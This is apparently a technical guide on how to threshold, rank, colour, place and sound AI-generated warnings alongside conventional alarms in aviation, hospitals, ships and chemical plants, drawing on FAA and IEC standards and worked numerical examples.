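Some predictions become more certain as the event approaches, so a system can require more certainty for distant events than for near ones. The Conflict Probe used by US controllers delays its alert until the prediction reaches a defined level of certainty. According to Rein and colleagues, it gives the full 20 minutes' notice for conflicts that are highly likely. If a conflict 18 minutes away is still doubtful, the controller loses little by waiting, because one of the aircraft may turn or change altitude in the meantime. Two minutes before the aircraft meet, waiting for more certainty would be dangerous.

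A delay can make a correct prediction late, and a fair test has to count these late alerts. In the engineering tests that Rein and colleagues analysed, the Conflict Probe almost never missed a conflict entirely, so the engineers counted alerts that came too late as misses. On traffic from the Washington centre, changes to the algorithm and its settings reduced false alerts from nine to four per true alert. The best hit rate barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.0%. These are the best results on each measure separately, so a single version may not have achieved both.

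In *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight controllers use the Conflict Probe in 12 simulated sessions. It showed red alerts for predicted conflicts and yellow alerts for possible near-conflicts. Controllers found the unimproved version's many yellow alerts distracting, but still wanted some information about aircraft that would pass close to each other. A technical fault kept the likelihood settings the same throughout, so the experiment could not show what level of certainty should trigger an alert.

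FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes a proposal to make the more urgent conflict alert near airports look 30 or 35 seconds ahead instead of 40. A shorter look-ahead gives aircraft more time to turn away by themselves before an alert sounds, and a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that it could reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. But cutting it to 30 seconds leaves a quarter less time for the controller to call the pilots and for the aircraft to change course. The FAA therefore ran an eight-week simulation in which controllers did not know which setting they were using.

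A team should record the alerts that its delays and confirmation rules hold back, because operators cannot report a warning they never saw. The FAA does this for areas where it switches off conflict alerts. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, reviewers examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered an alert there. If they find an alert would have been appropriate, the FAA switches alerts back on in that area.

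## Ranking AI warnings against other warnings

An AI warning that has passed its threshold still has to be ranked against the operator's other alerts. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety* reports that on Philips patient monitors, an active high-priority alarm stops the system from announcing lower-priority ones, which go to a drop-down list. An AI warning ranked too high could therefore hide a more important alarm.

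### Priority and confidence

An alert's priority depends on how soon the operator must act and how bad the result will be otherwise, while its confidence is how likely it is to be true. For example, one model may assign a 97% chance that a filter will clog by tomorrow evening, while another assigns a 20% chance that a patient will stop breathing within three minutes. An interface that sorts by confidence would list the filter warning first, even though the breathing warning has higher priority.

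Sorting warnings by confidence makes distant problems look urgent. In its 2020 amendment, the IEC calls an alarm "clinically nonactionable" if its priority implies a faster response than the condition needs, and considers such alarms harmful to operators' performance and patients' safety. A high-priority alarm about a problem predicted for tomorrow fits this description even if the problem is certain to occur.

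The opposite mistake is to rank an urgent warning low because it is doubtful. A nurse who sees a low-priority message will reasonably assume there is time to finish the current task, even if the patient is about to stop breathing.

Operators can also mistake a warning's rank for its certainty. If they take the top rank to mean "certainly true", every false alert at that rank will make them doubt the other warnings that share it, including conventional alarms. This mistake is avoidable. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that air traffic controllers often consider the minimum safe altitude warning more urgent than the conflict alert, although a larger share of the altitude warnings need no intervention.

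If a single rank blends priority and confidence, a "medium" alert might be a likely minor problem or an unlikely disaster, and the operator would have to work out which. The FAA rejected a similar ambiguity when it revised its alerting rule in 2010. Airbus wanted to use red for some failure flags that might need an immediate response in certain operations but not in others. The FAA replied that giving red flags two meanings would make errors more likely and slow the crew's response.

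### The rankings already in use

The table shows four existing or proposed rankings, from most to least urgent. Entries in the same row are not equivalent.

| Large aeroplanes | Medical equipment | Ships' bridges | Air traffic control (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical warning | High priority | Emergency alarm | Immediate danger |
| Other warning | Medium priority | Alarm | Risk of harm |
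| Caution | Low priority | Warning | Informational |
| Advisory | Information signal | Caution | Diagnostic or equipment failure |

The FAA rule on aeroplane alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks them by how soon the crew must know about a condition and respond to it. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and possibly a later response. The FAA circular ranks time-critical warnings, such as those for ground proximity, above other warnings.

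Designers must also rank warnings and cautions within their categories when necessary. The FAA added this requirement at EASA's request, because several alerts displayed together are not effective unless the crew can tell which to handle first. Some alerts may need a higher category in certain phases of flight. A forecast that a pump will fail in 20 minutes might be an advisory in cruise but a caution shortly before an approach that depends on the pump. Under the circular, manufacturers should document the ranking within each category and the reasons for it.

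**Medical equipment.** The medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, which IEC (2006) published and later amended in 2012 and 2020, uses a matrix of harm against speed of onset:

| Result if nobody responds | Immediate onset | Prompt onset | Delayed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

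*Subclause 6.1.2*, the standard's guidance on priority, explains the three columns. Immediate problems, such as a stopped heart, can cause injury or death within seconds to several minutes. Prompt problems, such as high or low blood pressure, take at least several minutes to cause harm, and delayed problems, such as the failure of a pump supplying maintenance fluids, take many minutes to hours. A sepsis warning that comes seven hours ahead would therefore normally have medium priority, whether the model's score is 15% or 90%.

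Under the amendment, a high-priority alarm should make the operator interrupt current work, a medium-priority alarm should make them re-plan it, and a low-priority alarm should affect their plans for later. *Subclause 6.1.2* advises manufacturers to choose the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows.

The same guidance makes it harder to separate priority from confidence. Manufacturers should base priority primarily on severity and speed of onset, but "also consider" the alarm's sensitivity and specificity. The guidance does not specify how much weight to give them. Sensitivity and specificity are properties of the detector, so a team can account for them once, during design. They do not justify a priority that changes with each new score.

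The medical scale can rank both forecasts and ordinary limit alerts. In *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe hospital software with 48 alerts, from simple out-of-range values to calculations of impending complications in patients on ventilators. The developers assigned each alert a priority based on what would happen if no one responded and how soon harm would begin. The paper describes the design, and Colquhoun and colleagues call for further study of how well the system works for very sick patients.

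**Ships' bridges.** The International Maritime Organization's 2010 standards for bridge alert management use four priorities. The third-highest, "warning", covers conditions that are not immediately hazardous but may become so. The standards also sort alerts into three categories by where the officer can assess and handle them. Category A alerts need a display such as radar, while category B alerts need only the central alert panel. The bridge crew cannot acknowledge category C alerts, which may come from the engine room. An AI collision warning would belong in category A because the officer has to examine the other ship's track.

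Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's 2025 handbook proposes four alert levels for air traffic control: immediate danger (an imminent near-collision), risk of harm (a predicted conflict), informational (a faulty landing beacon), and equipment failure (a radar outage). The last level describes the cause of the alert instead of its urgency. A radar outage in heavy traffic could need a faster response than a faulty beacon, so a designer using this scheme should still ask how soon the controller must act.

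### Three ways to place an AI warning

The simplest rule is to rank AI warnings only by urgency, using severity to break ties. This fits the existing hierarchies, and operators have to learn only one meaning for each level. It also works when nobody has checked the model's calibration. But a poor model can fill the top level with false alerts if the dangers it predicts are urgent. The team then has to limit false alerts another way, such as with a higher threshold or a second source.

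A team can instead rank alerts by expected loss:

expected loss = probability that the alert is true × harm if nobody acts

This formula uses all the available information and allows an unlikely disaster to outrank a probable inconvenience. Like the cost-based threshold, it needs calibrated probabilities and a single unit for all losses. A site that always puts danger to people above lost production can sort alerts on that basis first and use the formula only within each group. A more basic flaw is that the formula leaves out how soon each loss would occur. A large loss tomorrow can outrank a smaller one in two minutes, even if the operator could prevent both by dealing with the smaller one first.

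The third rule ranks warnings by urgency but caps the rank of those from unproven models. For example, AI warnings might rank no higher than a caution until the site has shown that at least half of them are true. The cap keeps a new and possibly unreliable source out of the top level and gives the supplier a clear target. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin offer some support for this idea, arguing that less noticeable signals for situations unlikely to become dangerous could improve trust.

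A cap can also mislead the crew about how quickly they must act, by showing a condition that needs an immediate response as a caution. Proving that the warnings are reliable may take years. A site that gets five warnings a year would need six years to collect 30, and if 15 of those were true, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV would still run from about 31% to 69%. A cap therefore suits frequent warnings about moderate losses better than rare warnings about deaths.

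Confidence can also affect when an alert appears without changing its rank. In the Conflict Probe, as Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe it, the advance notice falls linearly from 20 minutes for a certain conflict to 10 minutes as the probability approaches zero, so a conflict with a 50% probability would appear 15 minutes ahead.

### Three alerts at once

Suppose an operator at a chemical plant receives three alerts at once. A conventional pressure alarm shows that a compressor will trip in two minutes. One model gives a 90% probability that a pump bearing will fail within eight hours. A newly installed model gives a 30% probability that a seal near two technicians will start leaking toxic gas within five minutes. All other figures are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

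| | Pressure alarm | Bearing prediction | Leak indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| Time until the event | 2 minutes | At least 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Operator's action | Find the cause and open a bypass valve | Start the spare pump | Radio the technicians to leave |
| Time the operator needs | 70 seconds | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Time the action then takes to work | 30 seconds | None | 4 minutes |
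| Deadline for finishing the action | 90 seconds | 60 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Loss if the operator is too late | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss | 19 | 45 | 300 |

For simplicity, this example puts the leak at the end of its five-minute window. An earlier leak would leave even less time. The next table shows the outcome when the operator handles the alerts one at a time in each rule's order. Urgency appears twice because a team could measure it by the time of the event or by the deadline for acting.

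| Rule | Order | Too late for | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Pressure, bearing, leak | Leak | 300 |
| Urgency, by time of event | Pressure, leak, bearing | Leak | 300 |
| Urgency, by deadline for action | Leak, pressure, bearing | None | 0 |
| Expected loss | Leak, bearing, pressure | Pressure | 19 |
| Urgency by deadline, with AI warnings capped | Pressure, leak, bearing | Leak | 300 |

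The compressor will trip before the gas leaks, but the technicians need four minutes to get clear, so the radio call is more urgent. If the operator calls first, the call ends after 15 seconds and the valve is open after 85, five seconds before its deadline. If the operator opens the valve first, the call ends after 85 seconds, 25 seconds too late.

Ranking by expected loss gets the leak right but puts the bearing before the pressure alarm. The operator would spend ten minutes starting the spare pump while the compressor tripped, although the bearing could have waited. A better version of this rule would count only the loss that waiting causes:

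cost of waiting = probability × (loss if handled later − loss if handled now)

For the bearing, waiting 85 seconds costs nothing.

According to scheduling theory, if one person has several tasks waiting and some order would meet every deadline, then doing the task with the earliest deadline first will also meet them all. The operator therefore needs the probabilities to choose an order only when there isn't time for every task. If the radio call took 30 seconds, the operator could no longer finish both urgent tasks in time and would have to choose between expected losses of 300 and 19. With these figures, the leak should come first at any probability above 1.9%.

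The cap works poorly here because the newly installed leak model has no track record yet. Seven in ten such warnings would be false, but if a needless radio call counts as a loss of two units, the expected loss from calling is only 1.4. If the same model instead gave a 30% chance of a compressor trip that counts as a loss of 20 units, the expected loss would be 6, and ranking that warning below the proven pressure alarm would do little harm.

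The best general rule is to rank warnings by earliest deadline, use severity to decide between similar deadlines, and apply a cap only where a late response would do little harm. Confidence should appear separately. The example also assumes that the operator makes no mistakes and needs no time to read the alerts, so a margin of five seconds would be far too small in practice. For medical equipment, *Subclause 6.1.2* calls automatic protection highly desirable when harm can develop faster than an operator can respond. At the plant, an automatic bypass valve would leave the operator free to warn the technicians.

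### When the AI system and a sensor disagree

A qualified sensor is one that engineers have tested and approved for its task, and whose accuracy and failure modes are known. Its reading may seem to contradict an AI warning when the two refer to different times. For example, a steam gauge may read normal now while the AI forecasts a dip later.

If the sensor raises an alarm and the AI system does not, the alarm should keep its rank. The model may have missed the condition or may not have been trained to detect it. If the model detects signs that the sensor is faulty, such as a reading that has not changed for six hours, the interface can show that in a separate message beside the alarm. Whether to ever let an AI system hold back or demote a conventional alarm is a separate decision with greater risks.

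If the AI system warns and the sensor is silent, the team needs to know how much the silence reveals. Suppose the leak model gives a 30% probability that gas is already escaping. A nearby gas detector would sound in 90% of real leaks and in 1% of cases without a leak, but it is silent. If its errors are independent of the model's, then:

- The odds before considering the detector are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
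- Silence is 0.10 ÷ 0.99 = 0.10 times as likely with a leak as without one.
- The new odds are 0.43 × 0.10 = 0.043, or a probability of about 4%.

The detector's silence makes a leak much less likely but does not rule it out. With a loss of 1,000 units, a 4% chance still means an expected loss of about 40 units, twice that of the pressure alarm. If the model predicts a leak that has not yet started, the probability stays at 30% because the detector has nothing to detect. It also stays at 30% if the model already used the detector's reading, because lowering it would count the same evidence twice.

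The two sources directly contradict each other when they give conflicting estimates of the same quantity at the same time. For example, a gauge shows a tank 60% full, while a model that compares inflow with outflow estimates 97%. The interface should show both values in a single alert and mark them as conflicting. If the worse condition is credible, it should determine the alert's rank until someone resolves the disagreement. If the tank could overflow within three minutes and briefly closing the inlet does no harm, the operator should close it before investigating.

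Agreement between two warnings can also mislead if they share an input. In its circular, the FAA asks designers to assess whether a single failure could disable both a system and the alert that should report its failure. The same analysis is useful when an AI warning and a conventional alarm use data from the same pressure transmitter.

### Duplicates and rising scores

IEC's definition of nonactionable alarms includes signals about a condition the operator already knows about. If the operator has acknowledged an active low-flow alarm, an AI warning about the same low flow should not interrupt again, but it can add the likely cause of the low flow to the existing entry. It should interrupt only if it changes what the operator has to do or how soon, for example by showing that the pump will overheat in four minutes rather than twenty.

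More often, the AI warning comes first and the conventional alarm follows. The alarm should still sound, because the predicted condition has now occurred, but the operator should be able to see that it is related to the earlier warning. Similarly, the FAA circular recommends that cautions that can develop into time-critical warnings be presented consistently with those warnings. A forecast called "Steam pressure low: predicted" could become "Steam pressure low" in the same place on the screen. If the forecast had an unrelated name such as "Utility anomaly 7", the operator would have to make the connection during the emergency.

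Two alerts that occur together sometimes require a different procedure from the ones for each alert alone. For these cases, the circular describes a "collector message" that replaces the individual messages. Its example is an aeroplane that loses two hydraulic systems, which requires a different procedure than losing one. In a plant, a predicted failure of pump A and a fault in standby pump B could produce the single message "Cooling water: no reliable pump", with instructions to reduce the load.

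A model may also raise the score of a warning that is already on the screen. If the probability of a bearing failure within eight hours rises from 72% to 93%, the failure has become more likely but not more urgent, so the interface should update the score without interrupting the operator again. If the expected time to failure falls from eight hours to 40 minutes, the warning should move up in the ranking.

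A higher score can justify a new signal if it changes what the operator must do. An operator might have instructions to inspect the pump above 50% and change to the spare above 90%, so they need to know when the score crosses 90%. The team should also check what caused the rise. If a sepsis model uses doctors' orders as inputs, its score may go up because a doctor ordered blood tests after seeing the warning. Presenting that increase as new evidence would make the doctor's own suspicion look like independent confirmation.

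### Escalation and hysteresis

Escalation can mean raising an alert's rank or sending it to someone else. The rank should rise when the condition worsens or the deadline gets closer. When nobody responds, the system should normally send the alert to another recipient.

IEC's amendment defines three states for medical systems that can receive an operator's response. "Responsibility accepted" means that someone has taken charge of the condition. "Responsibility rejected" means that the recipient has declined, and the system can then escalate the alarm or redirect it to another person. If neither response arrives within a set period, the system enters "responsibility undefined". If an AI warning allows 20 minutes to act, a hospital might wait three minutes for the first nurse to respond and three more for the second before calling the nurse in charge, who would have 14 minutes left.

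Ranking warnings helps only if the warnings reach staff. The IEC distinguishes systems that confirm delivery of an alarm from those that only pass on information about it, such as a one-way pager. Systems that don't confirm delivery must carry a warning that staff should not rely on them to receive alarms. In both kinds of system, every device that signals an alarm must identify the alarm's source, so a nurse can see whether it came from the bedside monitor or from a predictive model.

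A silenced alert should return if it becomes more urgent. In US air traffic systems, controllers can suppress the alert for a predicted loss of separation, but not once the aircraft are too close. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest bringing suppressed alerts back after a set time or when the urgency increases, for example when the predicted loss of separation is 30 seconds away rather than 75.

Predictions often fluctuate, which can make an alert come and go or change rank repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a model's scores over six minutes are 68%, 72%, 69%, 71%, 68% and 73%. A system that raises an alert at 70% and clears it whenever the score falls below 70% would raise three alerts. Hysteresis prevents this by using one value to raise an alert and a lower one to clear it. If the system raises the alert at 70% and clears it only below 60%, the same scores produce one alert.

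The gap between the thresholds for moving a warning up and down should be larger than the ordinary variation in its score. If scores normally vary by up to four points in either direction while conditions are steady, the gap needs to exceed eight points. The same method works for ranks based on time. A bearing alert could move up when the shortest expected time to failure drops below 60 minutes and move down only when it has stayed above 75 minutes for ten minutes. Increases in urgency should take effect at once, because a delay would leave the operator less time to respond.

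Too much hysteresis leaves old alerts on the screen. The FAA requires alerts to disappear when their conditions end. Airbus asked for an exception when the data needed to determine this are missing, but the FAA kept the requirement. It added that if the system cannot tell whether the condition has ended and the alert persists, pilots should usually assume that the condition persists too. An AI warning should likewise keep its rank when an input fails.

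### Adding new alerts to an existing system

AI products often come with their own screen and alert ranking. An operator with two ranked alert lists has to merge them mentally during an emergency. The FAA circular recommends integrating new alerts into the existing system where possible and making them compatible with the aeroplane's original alerting philosophy. It discourages adding a second master light, the general signal that directs the crew's attention to the alert display.

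Integration is not always practical, because an older system may lack spare inputs or use incompatible technology. In that case, the circular allows individual indicators or an additional alert display. A separate system may also produce the new sounds, but only if the designers rank old and new sounds together so that the crew can recognise each alert and act on it in time.

A plant whose control system gives each alarm a fixed priority may have a similar limitation. If an AI warning's urgency changes, the team can still include it as two entries, one at each priority, as in the record for the pump bearing. The more urgent entry should replace the other when it becomes active, so that the operator doesn't have two alerts for one pump.

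According to the FAA circular, adding a separate sound system may require demonstrating any likely combination of simultaneous alerts. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Twelve new AI warnings and 200 existing alarms already make 2,400 pairs of one new warning and one existing alarm. The team can start with pairs that share a cause, such as the steam forecast and the compressor alarms, and with alarms that occurred together in past upsets. For each combination, it should check that the operator can tell which action to finish first and still meet the other deadlines.

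## Choosing colour, symbol, position and sound

Operators usually notice a warning's colour, symbol, position and sound before they read its text, so these features have to show its rank. Most of them already have a meaning on the operator's other equipment, and an AI product that gives them a different meaning causes errors.

*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) tested a monitor that shows nurses an AI model's cardiac-arrest risk score beside ordinary vital signs and alarms. After 15 minutes of training, only 73% of 22 intensive care nurses could confirm how severe an alarm was. Their previous system showed severity in red, yellow and cyan, but the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. Oh and colleagues identified this difference as a cause of the errors and expect training and practice to reduce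 them. Keeping the familiar colours would probably have prevented many of the errors.

### The colours already in use

| Urgency | Large aeroplanes | Medical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Warning: red | High priority: red, flashing fast |
| Middle | Caution: amber or yellow | Medium priority: yellow, flashing slowly |
| Lowest | Advisory: any colour except red or green | Low priority: cyan or yellow, usually steady |

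**Aviation.** The colours in the table come from the FAA rule on alerts in large aeroplanes. Advisories cannot be green because green usually indicates a normal condition, and an advisory indicates an abnormal one. The FAA first proposed to bar amber and yellow too. The final rule allows them, but a designer who uses the same colour for cautions and advisories must distinguish the two in another way, such as by shape. An appendix to the FAA circular still lists the stricter version in one place, so cyan or white is the safer choice.

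The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts, because crews who see these colours too often may become less sensitive to them. According to the FAA circular, a manufacturer who wants to use them for another function has to show an operational need related to safety. Weather radar and terrain maps qualify, but an amber border that only marks a panel as AI-generated probably would not.

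Har-El's *Visual alarm signals*, an annotated copy of a clause in the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, gives two viewing distances. Where staff need to see which device requires a response, they must be able to recognise the priority of its most urgent alarm from four metres away. The text that identifies the problem must be legible from one metre. A nurse four metres away can therefore see how urgent a problem is and walk closer to read what it is.

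One manufacturer's *Patient Monitor User Manual* gives flash rates of 1.4 to 2.8 flashes a second (Hz) for the red light and 0.4 to 0.8 Hz for the yellow one. Har-El's *Subclause 6.3.2.2* reproduces the standards committee's reasoning on colour. The committee added cyan as an option for low priority because a separate colour makes low priority easier to tell from medium. The monitor in the nurses' test did not use this option.

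**Process plants** normally set their own alarm colours in their alarm philosophy document. Many modern process displays show normal equipment in grey and keep bright colours for abnormal states, so that one yellow symbol stands out among 200 grey ones. A screen full of green "pump running" lights makes that symbol harder to spot, and so does an AI product's colourful dashboard of healthy scores, even if every score is correct.

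### Why a red-to-green confidence scale breaks these rules

If an interface colours confidence from red at 0% to green at 100%, a 97% chance that a filter will clog tomorrow appears green, which suggests that nothing is wrong. A 20% chance that a patient will stop breathing within three minutes appears red, which happens to suit its urgency, but a 20% chance of a clogged filter would be just as red. Reversing the scale makes the likely filter problem red and the breathing problem green. On both scales, scores near the middle look like cautions.

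The cardiac-arrest monitor avoids green but has a related problem. The ring around its score is white up to 40, yellow from 41 to 70 and red above 70. The manufacturer treats 40 and 70 as alarm limits, so the ring matches the alarm colours if a score above 70 calls for a faster response than a score of 60. But a patient at higher risk of cardiac arrest will not always have one sooner. The system also updates the score only every 30 minutes, so a red ring can show a score that is almost half an hour old. The display does give the score's age in minutes, which other AI displays could copy.

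Confidence can appear in grey, white or the alert's own colour, in one of these forms:

- **Text:** "72%" takes up little space and cannot be mistaken for a priority, but nobody can read it from across the room.
- **Fill:** A solid symbol can stand for a condition that a sensor has confirmed and a hollow one for a prediction. Partly filled symbols can show more levels but are hard to tell apart when small.
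- **Outline:** A dashed border can mark a doubtful alert without changing its colour or shape. It works for two levels at most.
- **Bar:** A longer bar can mean a higher probability, but operators may take it for something else.

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's air traffic handbook suggests a bar under an aircraft's data block to show how much time the controller has left to act. If another bar beside it showed confidence, a controller in a hurry could mistake a half-full confidence bar for half the time remaining. Using the bar for time and text for confidence is safer. Whether that text should contain a percentage, a frequency or a word depends on what operators understand.

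Designers should not make low-confidence alerts fainter. A 20% chance of respiratory failure still warrants a visible warning, and a faded one may be impossible to see in a bright room. Flashing, pitch and volume are also unsuitable for showing confidence because operators already associate them with urgency.

### Shapes for colour-blind users and bright rooms

Red-green colour blindness affects about one in 12 men of northern European descent, so a team of 20 such men has about an 82% chance of including at least one who has it. Some employers test pilots' and controllers' colour vision, but a hospital or plant can't assume that everyone sees its colours as intended. The compliance check in the medical clause on visual alarms specifies the observer's sharpness of vision and the room's brightness, but not the observer's colour vision. A commentator on Har-El's page therefore asks for shape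 codes as well as colour.

Anyone can have trouble seeing colours when the lighting or viewing angle changes. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin point out that bright daylight makes screens in control towers hard to see, and that some touch screens look washed out from the side. On one display system that US controllers use, the brightest available red is dimmer than the brightest yellow, green or grey. Red, the colour for the most urgent alerts, may therefore be among the first to fade in sunlight.

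The handbook suggests giving each priority its own shape as well as its own colour, an approach known as redundant coding:

| Level | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | Red | Square |
| Priority 2 | Yellow | Triangle |
| Priority 3 | Orange | Triangle pointing down |
| Advisory | Cyan | Diamond |
| Suppressed alert | Colour of the original alert | Circle |

Some displays in US air traffic control already use a similar system. The square and the diamond work well, but Priorities 2 and 3 could be hard to tell apart on a washed-out screen because they have similar colours and the same shape turned upside down. Orange may also attract more attention than its rank deserves, since the handbook describes safety orange as highly saturated and easy to track. Suppressed alerts are all circles, so they lose the benefit of redundant coding. A colour-blind controller might not know whether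 a suppressed alert is Priority 1 or Priority 2.

Adding one, two or three exclamation marks for low, medium and high priority, as the medical standard allows, would solve both problems. The marks have to be large enough for operators to count. The standard's committee considered a triangle with one, two or three curved lines, but some commenters objected that nobody could tell these apart at a distance of four metres. Another suggestion was to repeat the whole triangle one, two or three times.

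The FAA requires coding that doesn't rely on colour for alerts on single-colour displays, such as many head-up displays, which project information into the pilot's forward view. Its circular lists shape, location, texture, outline boxes, brightness and size as possible codes. A team can quickly test its own design by turning a screenshot grey and asking operators to rank the alerts by urgency. If they can't, the design depends too much on colour.

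Final tests need to use the actual screen in the room where operators will use it. The US Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013) collects FAA guidance that calls for production-quality hardware and for tests in darkness, against a bright forward view and in shafts of sunlight. One purpose is to confirm that "red looks red and amber looks amber".

### How fast to flash

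Flashing attracts attention even at the edge of vision, so designers should use it sparingly. The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023), written for control rooms, reserves flashing for events that need immediate attention. It allows at most two flash rates, both between 0.8 and 5 Hz and more than 2 Hz apart, with the faster rate for the more important event.

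The patient monitor's flash rates cannot satisfy this guide. Even if its yellow light flashed at 0.8 Hz, the top of its range, the red light would have to flash faster than 2.8 Hz, the top of the red range. A company that sells the same AI display to hospitals and factories therefore needs a separate setting for each.

Faster flashing appears more urgent, up to a point. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite an experiment by Chan and Ng in which a red light flashing at 4 Hz was the most effective hazard warning. But *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, a study of flashing objects at the edge of a screen, found that 2 Hz with medium contrast was enough for continuous work. People noticed at least 90% of the objects placed directly above, below or beside the centre, and this rate did not fall over time. The study recommends high contrast only for short, critical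 alerts, since strong flicker can irritate and tire people during long shifts. Most AI warnings should therefore flash at 2 Hz with medium contrast. Flashing areas should also be small, because large ones that flash more than three times a second can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

The symbol should flash, not the text, because words are hard to read when they keep disappearing. If text has to flash, the FAA research that the handbook cites recommends a slower rate of 20 to 60 flashes a minute, with the text visible 70% of the time. The medical standard also accepts text that alternates between normal and reversed colours.

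Flashing can also show whether somebody has responded. In *List of Alert icons*, from a manual for ships' bridge equipment, an unacknowledged alarm is a flashing red triangle containing a loudspeaker. If the officer silences the alarm, a line crosses out the loudspeaker but the triangle keeps flashing. Once the officer acknowledges the alarm, the triangle stops flashing and stays red. An AI warning can work the same way, so that acknowledging it doesn't make it look less serious.

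### Where the warning appears

The FAA circular recommends placing the master warning and caution lights in each pilot's main field of view, where they should take up at least one degree of visual angle, or about 12 mm on a screen 70 cm away. Time-critical warnings should be larger and normally appear on the flight display that pilots scan constantly, because the crew may not have time to look anywhere else.

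Warning, caution and advisory messages should share one dedicated area. If the area is full, the display should show how many alerts are out of view and how urgent they are. Text is acceptable if its height is at least 1/200 of the viewing distance, which is 3.5 mm at 70 cm. On a wall screen four metres away, the same rule gives 20 mm, so an AI panel designed for a desktop monitor may be unreadable there.

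Every message should name the system, then the specific part, then what is wrong with it. An AI warning can use the same order, as in "STEAM HEADER 2 LOW: PREDICTED". Starting with the name of the AI product would push the useful words to the end of the line.

### Whether to mark a warning as coming from AI

Some designers would put AI warnings in a separate, clearly labelled zone, mainly because an operator may otherwise mistake a model's inference for a measurement. If a model's estimate that a tank is 97% full appears where the gauge reading usually does, the operator may not realise that no instrument measured it. A separate zone also makes it easy to show that the AI system is out of service without raising doubts about the conventional alarms.

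Others would put all alerts in one list, because operators with two lists would have to merge them during an upset, or might look only at the one they know best, usually the older one. They could then miss a warning about escaping gas on the other screen.

The FAA circular supports using a single list. It favours integrating new alerts into the existing system, and its shared display area gives crews a consistent place to look. The FAA rule has no separate colour or category for alerts that a model infers.

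Windshear alerts are a useful precedent because some report windshear the aircraft has already met and others predict windshear ahead. The US Department of Transportation's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013) reproduces an FAA ranking of 23 alerts and callouts for aircraft with terrain-warning equipment. The warning for windshear the aircraft has met ranks first, and the predictive warning ranks eighth. Both are red because they are in the warning category, but they have separate names.

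The medical standard sorts displays by purpose. Signals that only give information must look different from alarms when viewed from one metre away. A risk score that a nurse may consult is information and can have its own panel, but a warning that the nurse must act on is an alarm and belongs with the other alarms, whatever technology produced it. Separating these two uses resolves much of the dispute.

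Oh and colleagues' test offers only limited evidence. The cardiac-arrest score has its own place in each patient's panel, and all 22 nurses found it when asked, but only 55% found its trend over time. The evidence is limited because every nurse saw the same layout, and because finding a score on request is easier than noticing it during an emergency. To compare the designs, a team could give half its operators a single list and the other half a separate zone, then measure how quickly they respond to each kind of alert and ask them which values a sensor had measured.

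The best starting point is one list for everything that needs action, with a separate panel for the model's scores and evidence. AI warnings in the list should have the same colours as other alerts of their rank, plus a dashed outline and a fixed word. "Predicted" or "estimated" is better than "AI" because it explains how the warning differs from a measurement. "AI" only identifies the kind of software that produced the warning, and operators may trust the warning too much or too little depending on what they think of AI in general. An estimate should never replace a gauge reading in the gauge's position.

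### Two senses, but one sound at a time

An operator looking at another screen can miss even a large red symbol. The FAA therefore requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses. These are usually sight and hearing, but vibration can replace either the visual signal or the sound. Advisories normally need to reach the crew through only one sense.

Every medical alarm needs a visual signal, and the manufacturer's risk assessment determines whether it needs another signal as well. According to Har-El's *6.3.1 General*, systems with high- or medium-priority alarms should add sound if no operator will be watching them continuously. Under this guidance, a medium-priority sepsis warning at an often-empty nurses' station would need sound.

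Sounds need stricter control than symbols because people can't listen to several messages at once. Under the FAA circular, only one aural alert should play at a time, and it should normally finish before the next begins. A more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would affect the crew's response. Suppose a spoken caution about steam pressure lasts four seconds and a gas warning arrives one second in. If a three-second delay would affect the operator's response to the gas warning, the system cuts off the caution. It may repeat the caution afterwards if the steam problem is still there.

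This works only if a single system controls all the sounds. An AI product with its own loudspeaker cannot detect when the main alarm system is already playing a spoken message, so it may play its own message over a more urgent one. If the AI product cannot use the existing sound system, the two systems at least need a connection that lets the more urgent alert silence the other.

The circular advises using fewer than ten distinct tones, including one for warnings and one for cautions. Advisories don't need a general attention-getting sound. A plant that adds 12 AI warnings should therefore reuse the existing tone for each warning's rank. An "AI sound" would give operators another tone to remember without indicating how quickly they must act.

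### How a sound conveys urgency

People generally hear a sound as more urgent when its pulses are faster, higher-pitched or louder. The patient monitor in the manual plays ten pulses every 10 seconds for a high-priority alarm and three every 25 seconds for a medium-priority one, or 60 pulses a minute compared with about seven. Nurses can hear that difference without recognising a melody. Two sounds should differ in more than one respect, because people can easily miss a small change in pitch alone.

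Volume can vary only within limits. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend making alerts at least 10 decibels louder than the usual background noise, with a maximum of 90 dB(A) for non-emergency signals and 115 dB(A) for emergencies. In a control room at 60 dB(A), a non-emergency alert can therefore be between 70 and 90 dB(A). Beside machinery at 85 dB(A), it would need to reach 95 dB(A), which is above the limit, so a light or a vibrating device is a better choice there. Varying the volume with a model's confidence would be especially risky, since an urgent but low-confidence warning could become inaudible.

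A sudden loud sound can startle operators when they need to think. The FAA advises letting each sound rise and fall over 20 to 30 milliseconds rather than starting and stopping abruptly.

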